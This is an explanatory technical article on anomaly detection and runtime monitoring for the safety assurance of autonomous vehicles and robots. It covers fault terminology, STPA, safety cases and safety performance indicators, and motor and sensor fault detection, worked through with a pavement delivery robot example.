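# Anomaly detection in the safety assurance of autonomous vehicles and robots

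## What anomaly detection does for safety

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for readings, behaviour or surroundings that depart from what engineers expect of a system. In autonomous vehicles and robots, its purpose is safety. These machines often have nobody aboard to feel the steering pull or smell a hot motor, so engineers use monitors to catch problems while the machine is running. A monitor is a component, usually software, that watches the system and raises an alarm when a set condition no longer holds. Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions*, counted about five times as many robotics papers on anomaly detection in 2022 as in 2015.

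Monitors also matter to the people who judge whether a machine is safe enough to operate. A manufacturer may argue that a defect is tolerable because a monitor will catch it in time. That argument depends on what the monitor can detect, how fast it detects it, and what the machine does next.

Suppose a small robot delivers parcels along pavements at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. It has two driven wheels, one on each side, and steers by turning them at different speeds. The distance between the wheels, called the track width, is 0.5 m. A radio link lets a remote human supervisor watch the robot's camera images and order it to stop.

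### From a worn winding to an injury

The trouble starts when heat damages the insulation on one of the right-hand motor's windings, the coils of copper wire whose magnetism turns the wheel. This damage is a fault, meaning a defect in a component or in software that may or may not have visible effects. For weeks the robot drives normally because the motor controller compensates with slightly more current. The defect may also come and go. If it appears only when the winding is hot, the motor may pass every test when cold. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, follows the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 in separating permanent, intermittent and transient faults, and notes that an intermittent fault can mean a component is close to breaking down.

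Then, on a warm afternoon, the current reaches its limit and the right wheel slows from 1.5 to 1.35 m/s. This is a failure, the loss of a function that a component or system should provide. Engineers disagree about how complete the loss must be. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary for control engineers, limits the word to a permanent interruption, while Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of a software vendor's manual, also includes a reduced ability to perform. The wider definition fits this case because the wheel still turns, but too slowly.

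A 10% loss of speed in one wheel makes the robot turn. The rate of turn is the difference between the two wheel speeds divided by the track width: 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3 radians per second, or about 17 degrees per second. If nothing corrects the heading, the robot follows an arc with a radius of 4.75 m, and after two seconds it has turned 34 degrees to the right and moved about 0.8 m sideways. In practice the navigation software would try to steer back, which allows more time to respond but also hides the fault a little longer.

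ISO 26262, as reproduced in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. A robot veering across a pavement is a hazard even if the pavement is empty, and it causes harm if it hits a pedestrian. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

These labels depend on which part of the system someone is responsible for. The engineer responsible for the whole robot sees the slow wheel as the cause of the veering, while the motor's designer sees it as an effect that needs explaining. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), an unapproved draft for spacecraft engineers, illustrates this with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The orbiter broke up because its wing had overheated and weakened. The wing overheated because foam from the external tank had punched a hole in its leading edge,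 and for the tank's designers the loose foam was the event to explain.

An anomaly is a departure from expected behaviour, readings or surroundings, and this chain contains several. The motor draws more current than it did last month, the wheel turns more slowly than the controller commands, and the robot's heading drifts away from the planned path. A monitor can detect the winding fault only indirectly, through measurements that each contain some error and come from sensors that can also fail. The earliest sign, the extra current, is the most valuable because it appears weeks before anyone is in danger.

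### Four steps between the fault and the harm

A monitor can interrupt the chain of events leading to a collision at any point, but only if something acts on its alarm. NASA's draft divides the work into detection, diagnosis, decision and response.

Detection means deciding that something unexpected or unacceptable is happening. It needs a limit between acceptable and unacceptable readings, a check that a reading beyond the limit isn't just a momentary glitch, and a message to the rest of the system. On the delivery robot, the monitor raises an alarm after the right wheel's measured speed stays 0.15 m/s below the commanded speed for several readings in a row.

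Diagnosis means working out which fault caused the anomaly, where it is and how severe it is. A low speed reading could come from a worn winding, a wheel clogged with wet leaves, or a broken speed sensor beside a wheel that is turning normally. NASA uses the term "ambiguity group" for a set of components that cannot be distinguished using the available data.

The decision is which response to choose, given which functions the robot has lost and how the failure could spread. For example, the robot could stop at once, or crawl to the edge of the pavement and stop there. Designers often make this choice in advance by linking a particular alarm to a particular action.

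The machine then carries out the chosen response. A machine with a spare part may switch to it and keep working. The delivery robot has no spare motor, so it has to change its goal from delivering the parcel to standing still without endangering anyone, and call the supervisor.

Diagnosis is the step that designers can most often postpone. Spacecraft commonly enter a protective mode before engineers on the ground look for the cause. A pavement delivery robot can do the same, since a needless stop usually only delays a parcel. For a car in the middle lane of a motorway, an abrupt stop is itself dangerous, so it is worth knowing first whether the fault is in the motor or only in the sensor that measures it.

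All four steps must finish before the spreading failure does irreversible damage. If the pedestrian is half a metre to the right of the robot, the robot covers that sideways distance in about 1.5 seconds at the rate of turn worked out above. The sensor delay, the transmission of its reading, the wait for repeated readings, the computation, the decision and the braking must all fit into this time. NASA advises engineers to add up these delays for every such mechanism and compare the sum with the time the failure takes to do irreversible damage. The sum also includes the delay of any person who takes part, so a remote supervisor who needs two seconds to notice the drift and press a button is too late.

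A small fault can be worse than a large one because it is harder to detect. In NASA's example of a leaking propellant tank, a big leak shows up immediately, while a small one can drain the tank before anything detects it. Similarly, a wheel loss of 2% rather than 10% could pass as ordinary measurement noise, but if uncorrected it would still carry the robot about 0.7 m sideways in four seconds.

### Anomalous does not mean dangerous

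Anomalies are often harmless. Nandakumar and colleagues describe a robot whose path planner, a learned model with some randomness, picks a route the robot has never taken before. The route is statistically anomalous, but nothing is wrong with it, and the robot reaches its goal in about the usual time.

Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* that a robot can behave anomalously again and again without ever failing, and that if a monitor raises an alarm each time, the false alarms overload the robot's operators and wear down their trust. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also suppresses some true ones.

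The opposite case, a danger without an anomaly, is more worrying. Suppose the delivery robot has passed the exit of an underground garage at full speed every morning for three hundred mornings, with a wall blocking the view on both sides. A car coming up the ramp would hit the robot, or swerve into someone else to avoid it. This danger was present every morning, so a detector that compares today with the past treats it as normal. The wheel speeds, radio link and camera images all match the record of previous days, and the detector raises no alarm.

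Organisations can also classify anomalies as normal. Leveson and Katz (2004), in *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, criticised spaceflight organisations whose definitions let them label any anomalous behaviour "in family", meaning within past experience, once somebody had accepted it, even if it did not meet the requirements. Because familiar behaviour can still be unsafe, engineers derive some monitors from the hazards themselves, such as a speed limit near blind exits that applies even when conditions look normal.

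Most fault diagnosis methods for mobile robots assume a defined model of what can go wrong, as *Fault-Diagnosis-Aware Adaptive Policy Switching for Robust Map-Free Mobile Robot Navigation* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. Anomaly detection has a major advantage over these methods because it also covers deviations that belong to no predefined class, so nobody needs to have foreseen the cause.

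### The terms of safety assurance

Functional safety is the absence of unacceptable risk caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as the worn winding. The functional safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) connects functional safety with faults and failures of components and subsystems.

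Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by a system's limitations when nothing in it is broken. Its standard, ISO 21448, also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. If low sun washes a kerb out of the camera image and the robot drives off the edge, the camera and the software may both have worked as designed.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that designers built a system to handle. Outside it, the designers' idea of normal behaviour may no longer apply. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a robot built for flat ground that ends up on a slope, and argue that a monitor should watch for the broken assumption directly instead of waiting for the robot to move oddly.

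A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, contrasts it with a single pass mark that every vehicle would have to reach. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the rules as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

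A minimal risk condition, which the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition", is the stable state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue, usually a stop in a suitable place. The place matters as much as the stop, since a delivery robot that halts halfway across a road is still in the way of traffic. In an April 2026 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE observed that the draft rules did not require a report when a vehicle reached this condition in an unsafe location.

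### Four groups of anomalies

What can go wrong falls into four groups, according to where a monitor has to look.

- The machine's own parts include motors, brakes, batteries, computers and sensors. The worn winding belongs here, and so does a wheel-speed sensor that sticks at its last value.
- Its connections include the radio link to the supervisor and the cables and messages inside the machine. The robot may turn into a street without signal, where an order to stop never arrives.
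- Its behaviour can be wrong while every part and every link is working. The planning software might, for instance, send the robot at full speed through a queue at a bus stop.
- Its surroundings may contain things for which neither the designers nor the training data prepared it, such as a flooded pavement or a film crew's cables.

The same symptom can come from any of the four groups. The robot may veer to the right because of a weak motor, a late steering command, a bad path chosen by the planner, or ice under the right wheel. Zhao and colleagues note that the data alone are usually not enough to identify the source. Their own classification has separate groups for sensor faults and cyber-attacks. Attacks need their own defences, and road vehicles have a separate standard for them, ISO/SAE 21434. However, a forged command would appear to a monitor on the robot as an odd message or an odd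 movement, so it fits within the groups above.

Testing before release finds many of these problems but cannot find them all, partly because there are too many combinations of conditions to test. Ten conditions that affect the delivery robot, such as slope, load, light, rain and battery charge, make nearly 9.8 million combinations if each has five levels. Testing each combination for one minute would take a single robot more than 18 years of continuous operation. Gupta and colleagues conclude that engineers can measure only part of the risk directly and must infer the rest. Learned software makes the problem worse, because a robot that repeats a task reliably where its makers trained it is more likely to do something unexpected in a new place. Engineers also run these tests on new machines, whose windings have not yet had time to wear.

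The UN rules allow for this. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, and require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are in service. That duty differs from the work of an onboard monitor. A manufacturer can study its fleet's records over several months, discover that one type of motor wears out early, and replace it, whereas the monitor on the delivery robot has about a second and a half to respond to a problem.

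## Choosing what to monitor

*Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test vehicle with a simple monitor that switches off the automated driving and warns the safety driver if the speed exceeds 40 km/h. Every monitoring requirement needs a signal to measure, a threshold and a response, and this rule has all three. To base a safety claim on the rule, the manufacturer must also show which danger the limit prevents and why 40 km/h is low enough to prevent it.

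*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) objects that engineers often monitor whatever data are available, or rely on judgement alone. Engineers can choose more systematically by starting with a harm and tracing it back to signals that give early warning, or by starting with the safety case and looking for assumptions that may become false once the machine is in use.

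### Working back from the harm

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software treated that signal as a touchdown and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the crash to show that a machine can destroy itself even when no component has failed. The false signal was normal for such sensors, but nobody had included it in the software requirements.

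Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers accidents of this kind as well as broken parts. Analysts model a machine as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then identify when a command would be dangerous. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the lander's crash to false feedback in this control loop, which left the computer with a wrong record of where the craft was. The computer then sent a shutdown command that would have been correct on the ground. A monitor could have interrupted this sequence by comparing the touchdown signal with the measured altitude.

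In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used the method to build working monitors for a simulated emergency braking system. The simulated car has a braking controller, which brakes in stages as a collision gets closer, and a speed controller, which operates the throttle. Whenever the braking controller acts, it sends a status number from 1 to 3 to the speed controller, which should then release the throttle.

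The analysis begins with losses, meaning unacceptable outcomes. For the car, these include injury, property damage and a ruined reputation. One hazard that could lead to these losses is being too close to the vehicle or pedestrian ahead. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the car as a whole must always keep a safe distance.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, with the driver at the top, the two controllers in the middle and the mechanical parts below. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, came when it wasn't needed, came too early or too late, or lasted for the wrong length of time. A command that would create a hazard in a particular situation is an unsafe control action. The situation matters because braking that starts early enough on a dry road may start too late on snow. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026)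 applies the same questions to a medical robot.

The analysts then look for causal factors, the reasons why an unsafe control action might occur. Suppose the speed controller keeps the throttle open while the car is braking. Its own logic may be wrong, the status message may arrive late, or the braking controller may have braked without updating the status. Each cause leads to a constraint on one component that software can check:

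- If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the speed controller must release the throttle.
- The time between successive messages must stay below a set limit.
- If the car is slowing by more than a set amount, the status must not be zero.

These constraints also determine where the monitors go. The first belongs at the speed controller, the second on the network and the third at the braking controller.

Gautham and colleagues tested the arrangement by injecting faults. In one run the braking controller braked but its status stayed at zero, so the speed controller kept accelerating. The distance to the object ahead fell to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before the distance became unsafe. The other two monitors did not detect it, because the network was delivering its messages on time and the speed controller was responding correctly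 to the status it received. In another run a simulated attacker flooded the network and delayed the sensor data. The network monitor and the monitor at the braking controller both raised an alarm, the network monitor much earlier.

The experiment is good evidence that a monitor's location matters. However, it provides little evidence of how many faults such monitors would catch on real roads, because it covered two simulated scenarios and the monitors' designers also chose the faults.

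Engineers can automate part of this work. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* presents a method in which engineers describe the hazards formally. A model checker, which explores the states a modelled system can reach, then generates rules that keep the machine out of the hazardous ones. However, such rules can restrict a robot so tightly that it cannot do its job.

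### Working from the safety case

A safety case written before release consists partly of predictions. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, a guide to robotics and autonomous systems, advises engineers to review the assumptions in the case and monitor each one that must be true for the system to be safe but may become false in operation. For example, if a camera needs a minimum amount of light, the machine should measure the light.

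Hawkins and Ryan Conmy turn this advice into a procedure. They take each claim and each piece of evidence in the safety case and ask what event during operation could defeat it. In their example, the safety case for a driverless car's object detection component relies on tests, which are valid evidence only if the test vehicle resembles the vehicles on the road. A workshop could undermine that resemblance by fitting a different camera, so the manufacturer needs to know about every such change.

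For each possible defeat, the engineers decide what to monitor, how to judge it and what triggers action. Triggers include a camera calibration more than six months old, an unapproved software version, and images whose light levels or colours fall outside the range in the test data. Several of these monitors are records that a person checks, and they need no software on the vehicle.

Numerical limits make an assumption easier to monitor. In *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, Muram, Javed and Punnekkat wrote safety contracts for driverless haulers in a quarry, each pairing assumptions with a guarantee. One contract guarantees safe travel at 20 km/h if the brakes, steering and obstacle sensors are working normally and the next 10 metres of the path contain no obstacle or bend. Another guarantees safe loading only if radio commands take at most 50 milliseconds and the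 vehicle's own commands take effect within 100 milliseconds. In simulation, a longer delay broke the second contract's assumptions, so its guarantee no longer held. The researchers then changed the slowing and stopping times and updated the safety case to match.

STPA and the safety-case method find some of the same problems, but each is better at finding certain ones. STPA's control diagram makes it easier to notice a status number that stays at zero, which may not appear in a test report. A replaced camera is easier to find from the safety case, because replacing it doesn't change the diagram.

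### A worked example at a garage exit

The delivery robot that passes a blind garage exit every morning needs a monitor even though nothing in it is broken. The table shows one possible derivation, with illustrative figures.

| Step | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot is in the path of a car leaving an underground garage |
| Safety requirement | The robot travels at no more than 0.5 m/s from one metre before a blind exit until its sensors have a clear view up the ramp |
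| Assumption | The robot's computed position along the pavement is wrong by less than 0.88 m |
| Measured signal | The difference between a position computed from camera images and one computed from a laser scanner |
| Threshold | More than 0.6 m in three consecutive readings |
| Response | The robot keeps to 0.5 m/s everywhere, and calls the supervisor if the difference lasts for a minute |

The speed limit comes from the stopping distance. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows at 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.2 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s, which would carry it well out onto the ramp. From 0.5 m/s it needs only 0.23 metres, so it can edge past the wall and still stop if a car appears.

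The assumption about position follows from how the robot slows for blind exits, which are marked on its map. It starts to slow when it computes that it is 3 metres from one. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s takes 1.12 metres, including the reaction time, and the robot must finish slowing one metre before the exit. That leaves 0.88 metres for position error. The alarm threshold is 0.6 metres, so that the robot can respond before a growing error exceeds that margin.

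Slowing down everywhere works as a response because the robot then meets the requirement wherever it actually is. The signal, which is the difference between the two position estimates, is less reliable than the response. The robot cannot measure its true position error, and the difference stays small if both estimates drift in the same direction.

A second assumption is that the map shows every blind exit. Comparing two position estimates cannot test this, because both can be accurate even when the map is missing an exit.

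### Finding a signal that the machine can supply

Often, one group of people knows what a safety case needs and another knows what a machine can measure. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe how they brought the two groups together in autotech.agil, a German research project. About 40 institutions took part in the project, which worked on four automated vehicle prototypes.

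A safety engineer would like to know the probability that a vehicle will miss a pedestrian at a crossing. The vehicle cannot measure this directly as it drives, because it has no record of the people it failed to detect. The specialists who build the detection software can suggest proxies, which are measurable quantities that tend to change with this probability. One might be how much the results differ between several versions of the detector. Others might be the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed, which all affect detection.

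The same specialists also work upwards from the ways their component can fail. Glare, overheating or a plastic bag over the lens can degrade a camera, so they may ask for a temperature reading and a flag that shows when the camera is useless. A computer that has stopped cannot report its own condition, so separate hardware has to monitor its heartbeat, a message it sends at fixed intervals, and detect the failure when the message doesn't arrive.

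Coordinators collect these proposals in a shared log, with a description, unit and range of values for each, and merge the duplicates. The engineers responsible for the vehicle's architecture then check whether its hardware and software can deliver each signal in time. If a signal is not available in time, the team has to find a substitute or do without the information.

Schubert and colleagues report that the software specialists often found these requests an extra burden, and that clear roles helped. They did not manage to link every signal formally to its requirement. This is a weakness for a safety case, because without those links it is hard to tell which claims lose their support when a later design drops a sensor. The process also does not set thresholds.

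### Safety performance indicators

Some claims can be tested only with data from many machines over a long time. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to look for such contradictions throughout a product's life. UL, its publisher, wrote the detailed checklists for cars and light cargo vehicles but expects many of the items to apply to other ground vehicles, which would include delivery robots.

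The standard's main tool for this is the safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator remains within limits.

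The operator could test the claim that the robot's map contains every blind exit by counting the times that any robot in the fleet brakes hard for a car emerging where the map shows no exit. One such event disproves the claim, but a hundred days without one do not prove it, because cars may have come out when no robot was nearby.

This count is a leading indicator because it can reveal the danger before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators count crashes and other incidents that have already happened. UL 4600 does not allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the two kinds, so that engineers can correct a leading indicator that predicts incidents poorly.

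Setting the threshold is difficult. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest acting when the number of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles is 10% higher than in testing. In their example, the test results were comfortably better than the safety requirement, so a 10% rise gives an early warning while the vehicles still meet the requirement. But detecting such a small change takes a lot of driving. Suppose testing found two misses per 1,000 miles. Over 200,000 miles, the expected number of misses would be 400, give or take about 20 by chance, so 40 extra would stand out. Over 1,000 miles, a third miss could easily be chance.

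*Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024) tested indicators of this kind on two automated driving systems in a simulator. The indicators helped identify hazardous situations, such as driving too close to the vehicle ahead, but they also produced false alarms and missed some cases. The paper concludes that engineers need to tune the thresholds to each driving system.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the manufacturer has to find the cause and respond. Ratiu and colleagues divide the possible responses into changes to the safety case and its indicators, to the fleet's operation and to the vehicles. The operator might lower the speed limit, keep the fleet out of certain streets or, in an extreme case, take every vehicle off the road while engineers correct the software or retrain a model. The time available depends on the danger and the size of the fleet, since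 a thousand robots will encounter the same problem sooner than ten. Software updates can make an indicator obsolete, so UL 4600 requires manufacturers to consider their indicators when they assess an update.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also allow a documented rebuttal. The manufacturer may argue, for instance, that the extra misses occurred in one isolated case, in weather that is unlikely to return. Such arguments will sometimes be correct, but they can also lead an organisation to accept a warning as normal, which Leveson and Katz criticised in spaceflight. Recording the rebuttal in the safety case at least lets a later reviewer check whether the weather did return.

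A monitor can grade a violation instead of treating it as simply true or false. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In their example, software that detects traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty below 0.001.

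Simply adding new results to these totals would change the figures only slowly. Ten more misses would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.952. The researchers therefore chose a rule that raises confidence gradually while the indicator stays within limits and cuts it immediately after a violation. They demonstrated the rule in a simulator, which supplied the true position of every cone. A fleet on real roads would need another way to find out which cones it had missed.

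### Causes that nobody thought of

Analysis produces monitors only for causes someone has thought of. For example, an engineer who never considers how a lander's leg sensors behave while the legs unfold has no reason to check for a false touchdown signal.

One reply is to search more thoroughly. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods had found and many more, often involving software and no failed component. They are advocates of their own method, though, and a method that finds more scenarios than its rivals may still miss some. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for writing the scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. However, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items in an analysis may grow exponentially,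 and suggests giving some of the repetitive work to language models.

Engineers can also monitor the hazard itself, whatever its cause. A monitor that measures the distance to the car ahead will react whether the cause is a bad status number, a slippery road or an unforeseen fault. Gautham and colleagues note that a violation missed at one level often shows up at another as its effects spread. The drawback is that an alarm set at the minimum safe distance sounds only when the car is already too close, while an alarm set to sound earlier will sometimes go off when the car would have slowed in time.

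Fleet data can reveal gaps in the monitoring too. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", indicators that test the other indicators. One of them records each loss that came without earlier warning from the indicators lower in the safety case. Each such loss points to something the analysis left out, but the manufacturer learns of the omission only after the loss. Ratiu and colleagues describe their set of meta-SPIs as an incomplete starting point.

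Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem (2022), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, accept that designers may be unable to list every uncertainty in advance. They want the machine to recognise when it may be facing an unknown hazard, react immediately and prompt its makers to redesign it. This depends on detectors for unforeseen scenes, which can help when the surroundings look unusual. However, they may miss a garage exit that is not on the map, because it may look like any other gap between two walls.

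## Detecting and diagnosing motor, actuator and sensor faults

A damaged motor winding affects the motor's voltage, current and shaft speed, which most robots already measure. But a steep pavement, a heavy parcel or a broken speed sensor can change the same measurements. A fault monitor therefore has to compare the readings with what they should be under the present conditions. Engineers can calculate the expected readings from an equation, compare sensors that should agree, or train software on recordings of healthy machines.

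### Where common defects appear

An actuator, such as a motor, brake or steering mechanism, turns a command into movement. The table lists common defects in actuators and in the sensors that measure them.

| Defect | What changes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit between turns of a winding | Resistance and torque per ampere fall | Higher current for the same load, and heat |
| Cracked joint in a winding | Resistance rises | Lower speed for the same voltage and current |
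| Worn bearing | Friction rises and the shaft knocks | Vibration at rates tied to shaft speed, and slightly more current |
| Weakened magnets (demagnetisation) | Torque per ampere falls | More current for the same load |
| Stuck actuator | Position no longer follows the command | A gap between command and position, often with high current |
| Weakened actuator | Movement is smaller than commanded | A gap that grows with the demand |
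| Biased sensor | Every reading is off by a similar amount | A steady disagreement with other sensors |
| Frozen sensor | The last value repeats | A reading without its usual noise that ignores changes in speed |

Vibration data needs more processing than current or temperature data. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (Khushiyant, 2026) used data from a six-rotor drone with chipped propeller blades. An unbalanced blade shakes the drone at a rate tied to its rotation, and in this case the extra vibration was between 80 and 150 cycles per second. Khushiyant scored short stretches of flight for signs of damage. When the scores used simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the readings, a damaged stretch scored higher than a healthy one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 86% when the scores used the strength of the vibration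 at different frequencies.

Combining several signals can reveal more than using one alone. Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*, describe an earlier experiment that combined motor current with vibration and detected motor faults with about 95% accuracy, though only in controlled indoor tests.

For wheel-speed sensors, *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) covers most faults with a single formula:

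measured speed = (1 − ε) × true speed + ε × false value

A healthy sensor has ε = 0. If ε = 1, the sensor is stuck at the false value, or has lost its signal if that value is zero. Values in between indicate a partial error. With ε = 0.12 and a false value of zero, a shaft turning at 400 radians per second gives a reading of 352. A partial error is harder to notice than a dead sensor because the reading still rises and falls with the true speed.

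### Predict, subtract and test

Model-based detection uses a model of the healthy machine to predict a reading. The monitor subtracts the prediction from the measured value and tests whether the difference, called the residual, is too large.

For a direct-current motor running steadily, the model can be one line:

V = R·i + k·ω

V is the voltage across the motor, i is the current, R is the winding resistance and ω (omega) is the shaft speed. R·i is the voltage drop across that resistance. k·ω is the voltage that the spinning motor generates against its supply, where k is a constant that depends on the magnets and the winding.

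Suppose the delivery robot's right-hand motor has R = 0.5 ohm and k = 0.05 volt-seconds per radian. It runs at 24 V, the most its battery can supply, and draws 8 A. The resistance uses up 4 V, which leaves 20 V, so the shaft turns at 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 radians per second. With a 40:1 gearbox and a wheel 15 cm in radius, the robot travels at its usual 1.5 m/s.

The heat that damaged the winding's insulation also cracks a soldered joint, which raises the resistance to 0.8 ohm. The load is the same, so the current stays at 8 A. The voltage drop across the resistance is now 6.4 V, which leaves 17.6 V, and the speed falls to 352 radians per second. The monitor still uses 0.5 ohm, so from the measured current and speed it predicts 4 + 17.6 = 21.6 V. The measured voltage is 24 V, so the residual is 2.4 V.

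A monitor that checked only the speed could not distinguish this fault from a hill. If a healthy motor needs 12 A to climb, the resistance uses up 6 V and the speed falls to 360 radians per second, nearly as low as with the fault. But the equation then predicts 6 + 18 = 24 V, which matches the measurement, so the residual is zero. When the current changes suddenly, the equation needs an extra term, or the test needs a short pause, because the winding opposes the change.

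Measurements contain noise, so the residual of a healthy motor is rarely exactly zero. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 V. A threshold of 1.2 V in either direction is then three standard deviations, and healthy readings cross it only 0.27% of the time. At 100 readings per second, that is about 970 false alarms an hour.

The usual remedy is to raise the alarm only when several readings in a row cross the threshold. If the noise in each reading is independent of the last, the chance that five consecutive healthy readings all cross it is 0.0027 to the fifth power, or about one false alarm in 2,000 years. The cracked joint still triggers the alarm because its 2.4 V residual is well above the threshold, but only after a delay of about 50 milliseconds, during which the robot travels 7.5 cm. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much time the robot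 has to stop.

### Why real noise is less kind

The figure of 2,000 years is far too high, because errors in real readings tend to persist. A stretch of cobbles may shake the motor for half a second, or 50 readings. Software that smooths a signal by averaging neighbouring readings also makes each reading resemble the one before it. The largest errors often come from the model.

For example, copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree Celsius, so a healthy winding that warms by 60 degrees goes from 0.5 to about 0.62 ohm. At 8 A this produces a steady residual of 0.94 V. Ordinary noise then often pushes readings over the 1.2 V threshold, and five in a row exceed it about every 11 seconds.

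Engineers can use a temperature sensor to correct the predicted resistance, or raise the threshold when the motor is likely to be hot. They can also set the threshold from long recordings of healthy driving, which contain the persistent errors that a bell curve does not account for.

### Adding up small differences

A resistance of 0.6 ohm instead of 0.5 gives a residual of only 0.8 V in a cool motor. The average reading stays below the threshold of 1.2 V, and the rule of five in a row would take about two minutes to raise an alarm. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, finds such small, lasting shifts sooner by adding them up:

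S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − κ)

Here r(t) is the latest residual, S(t) is the running total, and κ (kappa) is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at each step. The monitor raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit h. Designers usually set κ to about half the smallest shift they want to detect. A second total, with the sign of the residual reversed, detects shifts in the other direction.

With κ = 0.4 V and h = 4 V, noise around zero rarely builds up, because the total falls by 0.4 V per reading on average and cannot go below zero. With the 0.8 V fault, the total rises by 0.4 V per reading and reaches the limit after about ten readings, or a tenth of a second. If the noise were independent from one reading to the next, a false alarm would occur once in several thousand hours.

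But CUSUM also adds up the model's errors, so the warm, healthy motor's residual of 0.94 V would trigger the same test even faster than the fault does. Khushiyant met this problem on real flights, where a CUSUM test caught all twelve flights with damaged blades, after 21 seconds on average, but eventually raised an alarm on all six healthy flights too. Khushiyant concludes that such tests need a way to reset, but a lasting error in the model will build the total up again after each reset.

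### Observers and parity checks

The motor equation can check each reading separately. Many machines have quantities that no sensor measures, or that depend on what happened a moment ago. For these, engineers use an observer, a model that runs alongside the machine and corrects itself with each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + L × (measurement − prediction)

The difference in brackets is the residual, and the gain L sets how strongly the sensor reading corrects the estimate. If L is close to 1, the estimate follows the sensor even when the sensor is wrong, and the residual soon shrinks. If L is close to 0, small errors in the model build up. A Kalman filter, the best-known observer, calculates the gain from the expected errors of the model and the sensors. Khushiyant notes that the filter can absorb a weak fault when the fault is about as large as the disturbances it is designed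 to handle.

Comparing a motor's measured speed with its commanded speed can reveal a stopped motor but not a lost propeller, because a motor without its propeller still spins at the commanded speed. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-rotor drone that checks for both failures. When an operator jammed a propeller with a wooden stick, the drone detected the stopped motor within 27 milliseconds, fell from 1 metre to 0.45 metres, and recovered. To detect a lost propeller, an observer calculates how much thrust the rotors should produce and compares it with the drone's actual acceleration. In simulation, detection took 0.1 seconds in hover and 0.18 seconds along a curved path, with no false or missed alarms, but each test consisted of only 20 flights.

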